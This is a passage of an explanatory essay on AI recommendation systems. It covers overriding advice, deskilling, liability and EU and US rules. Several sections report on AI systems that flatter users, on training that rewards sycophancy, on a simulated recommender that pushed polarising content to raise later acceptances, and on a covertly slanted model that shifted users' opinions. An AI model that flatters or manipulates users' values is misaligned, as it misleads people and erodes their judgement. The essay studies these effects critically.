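A designer can help users recognize which advice to overrule without making the system more accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence matched their correctness. The better the match, the more often people's final answers were more accurate than both the AI's and their own first attempts. An employer could also give people with a good record more freedom to overrule the system. A court might let its best judges overrule the algorithm freely and ask the others to name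 a relevant fact the algorithm had missed. To do this fairly, the court would need years of data on each judge and an agreed definition of a good decision.

### Choices that depend on the user's values

Angelova and colleagues could score bail decisions because the law defines what judges should aim for. The Swiss caseworkers had no agreed aim, so $p$, $c$ and $w$ for their decisions would depend on whose aim was used to score them.

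The problem is worse when the choice mainly affects the user. Suppose the running app counts an injury as 10 lost minutes and recommends programme A to 100 runners. Sixty of them give an injury the same weight and accept. The other forty count it as 20 lost minutes, so they choose programme B instead.

| Whose weight decides what is right | Right choices if everyone accepts A | Right choices after the forty refuse |
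|---|---|---|
| The app's | 100 | 60 |
| Each runner's own | 60 | 100 |

The runners' final say made the results much worse by the app's standard, but by their own standards it corrected every mistake. Better data on injuries wouldn't settle which standard to use.

Accuracy still matters for the factual part of such a choice. A runner who takes B because she thinks it never injures anyone is wrong about B, however much or little she minds getting injured. A researcher could separate factual mistakes from differences in preference by asking each runner, before she sees any advice, how much avoiding injury matters to her, then scoring her choice by her answer.

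This works less well if, as McCord argues, people discover some of what they want only by choosing. If a woman says one week that job security matters most to her and leaves a secure job the next, the researcher can't tell whether she made a mistake or changed her mind.

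## What repeated advice does to people's values and skills

Suppose the woman who left her secure job had spent months asking a chatbot about her career. Its advice might have changed what she wants. It might also have left her worse at judging jobs for herself, because she would have had less practice. An experiment on a single decision can't detect either effect.

### Losing autonomy in one field

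Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that autonomy requires competence and values of one's own, and that decision support can erode both in one field of activity without affecting the rest of a person's life. A doctor who has come to depend on a diagnostic system may still manage her savings as well as before. A survey asking how much control she has over her life in general could therefore miss the loss.

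A user's competence can suffer while she is using the system, because its failures are seldom obvious. A radiologist can see when a patient has breathed during a scan, and knows not to trust the image. But a wrong diagnosis from an AI system usually looks just like a right one, so she can't tell when to stop relying on it and start checking.

Over time, a doctor may also lose knowledge and skill because she practises less, which Buijsman and colleagues call cognitive deskilling. They cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with support software did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. Metacognitive deskilling is a loss of confidence in one's unaided judgement. The two make each other worse, since a doctor who knows less and doubts what she knows will rarely overrule the system.

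Whether a person's values are her own depends partly on how she came to hold them. Everyone's values change, but Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a change is authentic only if the person can become aware of it. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her most central commitments.

A study by Jakesch and colleagues shows how people's opinions can shift without their noticing the influence. Participants wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that had an undisclosed slant towards one side. Their posts tended to lean the same way, as did the opinions they gave the researchers afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view.

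The experiment is good evidence that a system can influence people without their noticing. It is much weaker evidence that many small influences add up to a lasting change in what someone cares about, because an opinion about social media is not a central commitment and the researchers asked for it soon after the writing task. Buijsman and colleagues present this cumulative effect as a postulate.

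They worry more about a change in values than a loss of competence because a change in values is harder to detect and repair. The doctor can test her skill by working without the system for a week, but she has to examine her values using the values she has now.

### How training can reward flattery

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of chatbot answers. They train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these ratings, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people rate agreement above useful criticism, this process rewards sycophancy, a system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

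Suppose a runner asks a chatbot whether her coach was unfair to drop her from a relay team. If 70% of users would approve of the answer "yes, he was unfair" and 50% would approve of "he may have had a reason, so ask him", training on approval favours the first answer. This happens whether or not the coach was unfair, because users rate the answers before they have spoken to him.

Training a system for engagement over a longer period can reward it for changing what its users want. For example, the running app might make ten suggestions a week and be rewarded in training for each one a runner accepts over ten weeks.

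| The app's approach | Weeks 1 and 2 | Weeks 3 to 10 | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest what she already likes | 6 a week | 6 a week | 60 |
| Start with stories about record-breakers, which make her keener on hard training | 4 a week | 9 a week | 80 |

Training that scored each week separately would favour the first approach, because the stories reduce acceptances by two in each of the opening weeks. Training that scored the ten-week total would favour changing her ambitions, even if no developer had thought of doing so. Kasirzadeh and Evans, whom Buijsman and colleagues cite, found this pattern in a simulated recommender system. The system promoted polarising political content early on, which made users more likely to accept its later recommendations.

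### How often chatbots flatter people who ask for guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real use. The company took a million conversations with its chatbot from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 6% of them, or 38,000, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of these 38,000, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

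An automatic grader, itself a Claude model, checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure and kept its praise in proportion. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationship conversations made up an eighth of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones.

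Claude usually gets only one side of a quarrel, and some of its sycophantic replies agreed that the other person was in the wrong. Users also argued back more often about relationships, in 21% of conversations against an average of 15% in other areas. The rate of sycophancy was 18% when users argued back, twice the rate when they didn't. A person who keeps pressing for the answer she wants is therefore more likely to get it, and may then mistake it for an independent opinion.

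Anthropic used these patterns to train its next models. It then tested them on the openings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed too. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy considerably when they measure it and train against it.

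### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Flattery does limited harm if the user ignores it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked beyond flattery for signs that conversations had distorted what people believed, valued or did. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for these signs, from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

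Most of the ratings measure the potential for distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what a user really values or what she did next. The researchers also counted conversations with signs that a distortion had happened.

| What was at risk | Example of severe potential | Share with severe potential | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion that people are spying on him | 0.076% | 0.048% |
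| Value judgements | A user relies on Claude to tell her what is right and wrong | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | A user hands over many personal decisions to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The percentages are tiny, but 0.048% of this sample is about 700 conversations in a week. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in some areas, occurring in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle compared with under 1% of those on software. People whose actions went wrong had often sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, and regretted it at once. Some complained that the words didn't sound like them.

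The finding of no distorted values is weak evidence that such distortion is rare, because the method could detect it only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. The count would be close to zero whether unnoticed shifts in values were common or never happened.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs, which most of them still held. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them had noticed. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect changes that users don't notice.

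The researchers then tested whether a preference model would reward answers that take over a user's judgement. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to do this and collected 32 answers to each. Picking the answer that a standard preference model scored highest barely changed how often Claude took over. The developers had trained the preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. This may explain why it didn't favour flattery as strongly as raw user ratings would, but it didn't reliably discourage these answers either.

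### What sycophantic advice does to the person who gets it

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments because records of conversations can't show what a user would have thought after more candid advice. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

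In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot either about as sycophantic as commercial models or less so.

| Effect of sycophantic advice, compared with less sycophantic advice | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
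|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

People also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on such ratings would teach it to flatter. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so part of the effect may have come from what it left out.

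Both effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, probably because they already knew a lot about them. Nobody could check who had been right in these real conflicts, so some participants may have been correct to feel more justified. The experiments also measured intentions just after one conversation and didn't check whether anyone later apologised. They show that flattery affects how people judge a particular quarrel, but a woman who becomes less willing to apologise to her sister may still value the relationship as much as before.

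### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial by Google DeepMind, in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that kept no information between sessions, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that had a profile of them from a questionnaire.

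Repeated use mattered more than personalisation. In all three groups, people felt a little closer to the chatbot with each session, considered it more competent and useful, and said they were more willing to take its advice. Personalisation didn't make closeness grow faster. After the first session, people with the personalised chatbots were less willing to take advice than the rest, perhaps because personalisation felt intrusive from a chatbot they had only just started using.

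On the last day, the researchers tested whether people relied on AI too much. They offered participants a bonus for listing workable uses for a paperclip and supplied 20 suggestions from an AI assistant. Half were possible, such as resetting a router, and half were impossible, such as slicing bread. The three groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions.

We can learn little from this result about whether five days of advice made people rely on AI more. Participants did the task only once, and every group used the chatbot, so there was no baseline for their reliance. Someone may also copy a silly use for a paperclip to earn ten cents but still be careful about advice on her marriage.

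The most worrying finding is that participants whose chatbot kept no information, or remembered earlier conversations, became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile showed no such drop for friends and experts. If the discomfort lasted, users would lose a way of noticing bad advice, since a friend who knows both people in a quarrel can point out what the chatbot has missed. But the trial ended after five days and had no group without a chatbot, so answering questions about relationships could have had some effect of its own.

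### Which changes of value a person would endorse

Good advice should sometimes change what people care about. For example, Giubilini and Savulescu's moral adviser prompts a user to reconsider a principle. It is hard to distinguish such a change from one the user would reject.

Suppose two runners counted an injury as 20 lost minutes when they joined the app, and a year later both count it as 10. One of them read about how people recover, ran two races and found that she loved racing more than she had expected. The other got praise from the app whenever she chose a harder programme, and never noticed that her attitude had shifted. They would answer a questionnaire identically, but the first runner can explain her change and say whether she is glad of it, while the second would have to learn of hers before she could do either.

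Buijsman and colleagues' awareness condition separates these cases, but it is only a minimum requirement. A runner might become aware of the change and dislike it, or like it until she learned about the praise. A better test would be whether she wanted to keep her new values after learning that they had changed and how. This test covers more cases than the usual theories of manipulation because it applies even if nobody intended to influence her.

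It is less clear whether her earlier or later values should decide. If the later ones do, a system could pass the test by changing her so thoroughly that she approved of the result. Most of the users Sharma and colleagues found acting on false beliefs kept believing them. Giving the earlier values a veto would be too strict, since many parents are glad to have priorities that would have bored them at 20. Her endorsement would probably be most convincing if she knew how the change came about, had spent time away from the system, and could compare her present view with what she wrote before she started using it. She should also reflect without the chatbot, because a sycophantic one would tell her that the change suits her.

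A researcher could test for such changes with the running app. She would ask new users how many minutes an injury is worth, then randomly give half of them a version that counts an injury as 10 minutes and the other half a version that counts it as 20. If the two groups' answers had diverged a year later, the app would have caused the difference. She could then tell the users about this, ask them to take a month off from the app and see how many wanted their old values back.

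The fear that months of advice will change people's values is plausible but almost untested. None of the studies described here tracked people's values over months. Cheng and colleagues measured people's views after one exchange, and the DeepMind trial lasted five days and measured attitudes to chatbots and advice. Luettgau and colleagues waited two to three weeks, but asked what people had done and how they felt.

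### Doctors who work with and without AI

There is more evidence on skills, but it conflicts. The best-known study is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

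The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of the 648 after. If the software caused the drop, using it on some days led doctors to miss adenomas in about one additional patient in 17 on the days they worked without it.

But the study didn't include clinics without AI for comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*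 (2026) adds that doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in each period.

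| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate, 31% lower, is outside that range, but the two margins of error overlap and the studies counted different growths. Several of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies after giving up the software, so the trial provides weaker evidence about them.

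The timing may explain much of the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. They cite research in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the software was on, and a habit like that could fade once doctors stop using the software. A temporary effect would still matter in a clinic that switches the software on and off.

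Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline after AI arrived. However, doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could hide a loss of skill. In October 2026, Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* classed the evidence that clinicians lose unaided skill as only a "signal", because it came from a single before-and-after study. The review appraised the Polish study but not the Norwegian trial.

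### Skills a person can afford to lose

People who are still learning may be more at risk than experienced doctors, because they may never acquire the skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a 2026 experiment with 354 people, about half were randomly chosen to have an AI assistant while working on fractions. They could ask it for help or type "answer?" to get a solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. People who had used it solved fewer of the remaining problems than people who had worked alone, and gave up more easily.

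How people use the help also seems to matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. How much they had still reasoned for themselves mattered more to their later performance than how often they had asked. People who struggled with the puzzles may have both asked for more help and reasoned less, so the study doesn't prove that the help caused the difference. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that assistants that guide people without giving answers can prevent a loss of skill, but have not yet made people more skilled than those who practise without AI.

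Some skills are not worth protecting. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Buijsman and colleagues think a programmer may lose little by forgetting how to write code unaided if she produces better code with an assistant. The loss becomes serious when she needs the skill to judge the assistant's work or to work out what she wants. The running app could cause both kinds of loss.

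| What the runner can no longer do | What she has instead | How much it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Work out her pace in her head | A calculator she can check it on | Hardly at all |
| Write a training programme | The ability to tell a sensible programme from a dangerous one | Little, as long as she keeps that ability |
| Tell ordinary soreness from an injury | Advice from an app that relies on her reports of pain | A great deal, because neither she nor the app will notice a mistake |
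| Say how much a race matters to her | The weight the app gives it | A great deal, because the app is now choosing her goals |

The override calculation also shows how much results suffer when a user gets worse at judging advice. With a system that is right 80% of the time, the user who caught half of the wrong advice and rejected a tenth of the right advice reached 82 right decisions in 100. Suppose that after a year of relying on the system she still rejects a tenth of the right advice but catches only a fifth of the wrong advice. She now makes 76 right decisions, so her overrides, which used to improve the results, make them worse. She would do better to accept all the advice and get 80 right, but then nobody would be checking the system.

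She is also unlikely to notice the decline, since she would need the same skill to see which mistakes she had missed. Programmers who learn with AI may face this problem early. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novices, in which those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Programmers need those abilities to check code that an AI has written.

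Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people work of their own instead of leaving them to correct a machine. In a breast-screening study they cite, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and either could refer a woman for further tests. The clinic found more cancers with less work, and the radiologist kept practising on every scan. The running app could similarly have a runner plan one week in four herself, and comment on her plan only afterwards. She would find out whether she could still plan her own training, and her plans would provide data on what she chooses without the app's suggestions.

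## Who answers for a recommended choice

A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug on a system's recommendation may get the blame because her name is on the prescription, even if she has lost the skill to check the system's advice.

There are good reasons to hold the person who makes a decision responsible for it. Someone who expects to answer for a choice has a reason to make it carefully, and anyone the choice harms knows whom to ask for an explanation. But blaming the user is fair only if she could have chosen better. To do that, she needs enough knowledge to notice a mistake, time to look for it, and the power to refuse the advice without penalty. A loan officer who reviews a system's recommendations could lack any of these.

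| What the officer needs | How she might lack it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Her screen shows a recommendation without the facts behind it |
| Time | She gets 80 files a day, or six minutes each, and a proper check takes 20 |
| Power to refuse | The software lets her reject applicants it approves, but not approve applicants it rejects |
| No penalty for refusing | Her manager questions every override and never questions an acceptance |

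In an eight-hour day she could check 24 of the 80 files properly. If a mistake gets through in one of the other 56, the manager who set her workload is usually more to blame than she is. She can still be at fault if she misses something obvious, such as a first page that lists somebody else's debts, because six minutes is plenty of time to notice that. She should also at least tell her manager she can't check the rest. An officer who lacks all four has formal authority but little real authority, so blaming her does nothing to correct the people who control the result.

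### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This person is a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly the plane themselves. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated planes. One pulled the nose up and stalled the plane. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot began to correct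 the mistake.

American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but not yet on this plane. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish concludes that control has spread to designers and managers while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. She doesn't oppose automation, which has made flying much safer overall.

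The autopilot was an acting system. A person who receives a recommendation has more control than those pilots did, because nothing happens until she decides. That also makes it easier to blame her, since everyone can point to the moment when she said yes.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, while its display indicated to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks operators are more likely to take the blame just after a highly publicised accident, and the Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Her article covers public perceptions of a few well-known cases, so it doesn't measure how often courts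 blame the wrong person.

### Rules that put a person in charge

Many governments require a human to review what an algorithm recommends. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, others emphasize that officials may disagree with the software, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement, though none of these defines the term.

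Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, because they follow wrong advice and overrule good advice. The policies also do harm by making bad systems look safe enough to adopt. Officials can praise an algorithm for being more accurate than people, then blame the person who was supposed to check it when it fails. For example, Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

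In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that facial recognition hadn't failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system at all.

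Courts can do the same. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if judges may use it only to support sentences they would have chosen anyway.

His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. The American social workers who investigated reports of child abuse did better with a risk score than without one, and about a tenth of the bail judges outperformed their algorithm. But his remedy allows for such cases. Before an agency uses a system, he wants the agency to publish evidence that the system suits the decision and that staff can oversee it, and to get public approval. The social workers' agency could probably provide that evidence, but Detroit's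 police could not.

One could reply to both Green and Elish that removing the human may leave nobody answerable. Software can't apologise or lose a professional licence. Its developers can say they never foresaw the case, and the agency can say it trusted the developers. Philosophers call this a "responsibility gap". Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way, and Green also rejects leaving decisions to the algorithm alone.

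The reply shows that somebody must be answerable, but that person needn't be the one who clicks "approve". The head of an agency could sign a statement that the system is accurate enough and that staff have time to check it, and then answer for the mistakes staff had no realistic chance of catching. Taking the blame is a separate job from handling appeals, so a rejected applicant would still need someone who can hear her case and change the result.

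### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law treats decisions made by software alone more strictly than decisions people make with software's help. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

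Read literally, Article 22 doesn't cover prescriptive systems, because a person makes the final decision. The EU's highest court closed part of that gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. When she asked what information SCHUFA held about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

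The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges also worried about a loophole if only the bank were treated as making a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

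A credit score is a prediction, but the same reasoning should apply to a recommendation that officials nearly always follow. The German court still had to check whether German law validly authorised credit scoring, which the judgment did not ban.

The ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. This can be hard to establish, because officers who refuse nearly every applicant with a low score may have read each file and reached the same conclusion. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with the score as a sign that a decision is really automated. A bank could satisfy that test by overruling a few scores at random, which would make its decisions worse.

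Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that they would abandon the current prohibition, which has limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a compromise text from April that keeps the prohibition but would let a company use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, EU governments agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

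### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act can apply even to a system that only recommends a choice. It sets duties for "high-risk" uses, which include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions as a particular concern for systems that recommend decisions.

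Article 14 covers an overseer's knowledge and power to refuse, but not how many cases she handles or what happens to her if she refuses too often. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, goes further by telling organisations to give reviewers enough time and not to use oversight to shift responsibility when a system fails.

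Awareness of automation bias alone is unlikely to reduce it much. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and told to verify a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, adds that the Act's awareness requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

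Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the police may be exempt where lawmakers consider the check disproportionate, so even this rule might not prevent an arrest like the one in Detroit.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed all of these duties (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that assess loan applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

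### Reviewing the basis of medical advice

In American law, whether software that advises clinicians is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether they can check its reasoning. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software from the medical device rules, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption has four criteria. One excludes software that analyses medical images, so a program that reads mammograms doesn't qualify, even if the radiologist makes the final decision. Another requires that the software let clinicians independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

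The FDA revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Under the earlier policy, exempt software had to offer a list of options. The agency now also tolerates software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation if it meets the other criteria, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Designers can therefore suggest one treatment instead of listing several, which makes the clinician's ability to check the recommendation more important.

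The FDA holds that a clinician may be unable to review the basis of advice if the software is meant for time-critical decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) observes that the FDA's commissioner presented the January changes as promoting AI, although the guidance never specifically mentions it.

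The American test is about what the software allows and what its maker intends, whereas the court in SCHUFA looked at what lenders do. Each of the three rules could fail to cover a case that another would cover.

| Rule | What it turns on | A case it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | How strongly the final decision draws on the system's output | A score that influences many decisions without settling them |
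| Article 14 of the AI Act | Whether people can oversee a high-risk system | An officer who may override the system but has no time to |
| The FDA's exemption | Whether a clinician can review the basis of the advice | A doctor who could read the reasons but never does |

### Investment advice and discretionary management

Finance has had a similar distinction for much longer. An investment adviser recommends a fund and the client decides whether to buy it, while a discretionary manager buys it for her under a general mandate, as an agent would.

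The EU's main investment law, the MiFID II directive, requires both the adviser and the discretionary manager to assess suitability. They have to ask about the client's knowledge, finances, goals and tolerance for risk, and may recommend or buy only what fits the answers. The manager has extra duties because the client doesn't approve each trade. For example, the manager must tell the client promptly if the portfolio loses 10% of its value. Under the rules, using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability.

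An adviser is responsible for the quality of a recommendation even though the client makes the decision. If he recommends shares to a woman who wants growth and can afford to lose money, she bears the loss if the market falls. But he is at fault if he recommends the same shares to a widow who needs the money next year, even if she signed for the purchase.

This division of responsibility would suit many prescriptive systems, because it makes each side responsible for the part it controls. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot. A financial adviser knows he is giving personal advice and has to ask questions before giving it, while a chatbot may recommend a pension fund in the middle of a conversation about holidays.

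### How jurors judge professionals who use AI

The threat of a lawsuit can make a recommendation almost as binding as an order. In a 2021 experiment by Tobia and colleagues (described in Medical Xpress, 2021), 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor whose patient was harmed. An AI system had recommended either a standard or an unusual dose of a drug, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice.

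Participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. But they were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose, according to Health Imaging. One of the researchers told Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* that lawyers had thought rejecting unusual advice was the safest course. Participants seemed to care both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI. A doctor whose system recommends something unusual may therefore have no safe option.

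A later study led by Grayson Baird asked mock jurors to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors blamed the radiologist more if an AI had spotted the abnormality. If the AI had missed it too, they were about as likely to side with the radiologist as when there was no AI, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. Using an AI therefore exposed radiologists to more blame when they wrongly disagreed with it, but gave them no extra protection when they agreed.

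In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, this kind of penalty makes a doctor order a test she considers unnecessary. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for possible bleeding, and ten patients really are bleeding. A radiologist using her own judgement would follow up 45 and dismiss 55, one of them wrongly. If she fears a lawsuit, she may follow up all 100, which catches the tenth patient but puts 54 others through needless tests. The extra tests could well be worthwhile for bleeding in the brain but not for a lump that would never cause harm, and fear of a lawsuit could lead her to order them in either case. One of the researchers made a similar point in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), saying that patients bear the anxiety and cost of follow-up care.

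Hospitals can reduce this pressure. In Baird's study, jurors were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates. If nine in ten of its alarms are false, ignoring one looks much more reasonable. The team's next experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 people a case in which a radiologist dismissed an AI's correct warning. The case had two versions, with the same mistake and injury but a different way of reading the scan. About 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

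Buçinca and colleagues found that forming an opinion before seeing advice can also reduce over-reliance, so this procedure may help patients as well as radiologists, though the jury experiment didn't test that. All these results come from people who read short invented cases without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Many real claims never reach a jury. In Europe, judges usually decide them, and they may think differently from jurors.

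### Choosing for oneself and choosing for others

A runner who picks her own training programme also bears the result, so who is to blame matters less than which mistakes she could have avoided.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| She accepts a 5% risk that the app estimated correctly, and gets hurt | Nobody, since she took a reasonable risk |
| She is a novice, and the app recommends A because its log makes A look safe | The app's makers, since she couldn't see the error |
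| The app asks about pain and she hides her sore knee | Mostly the runner |
| A shoe company secretly paid for A to come first | The app's makers and the shoe company |

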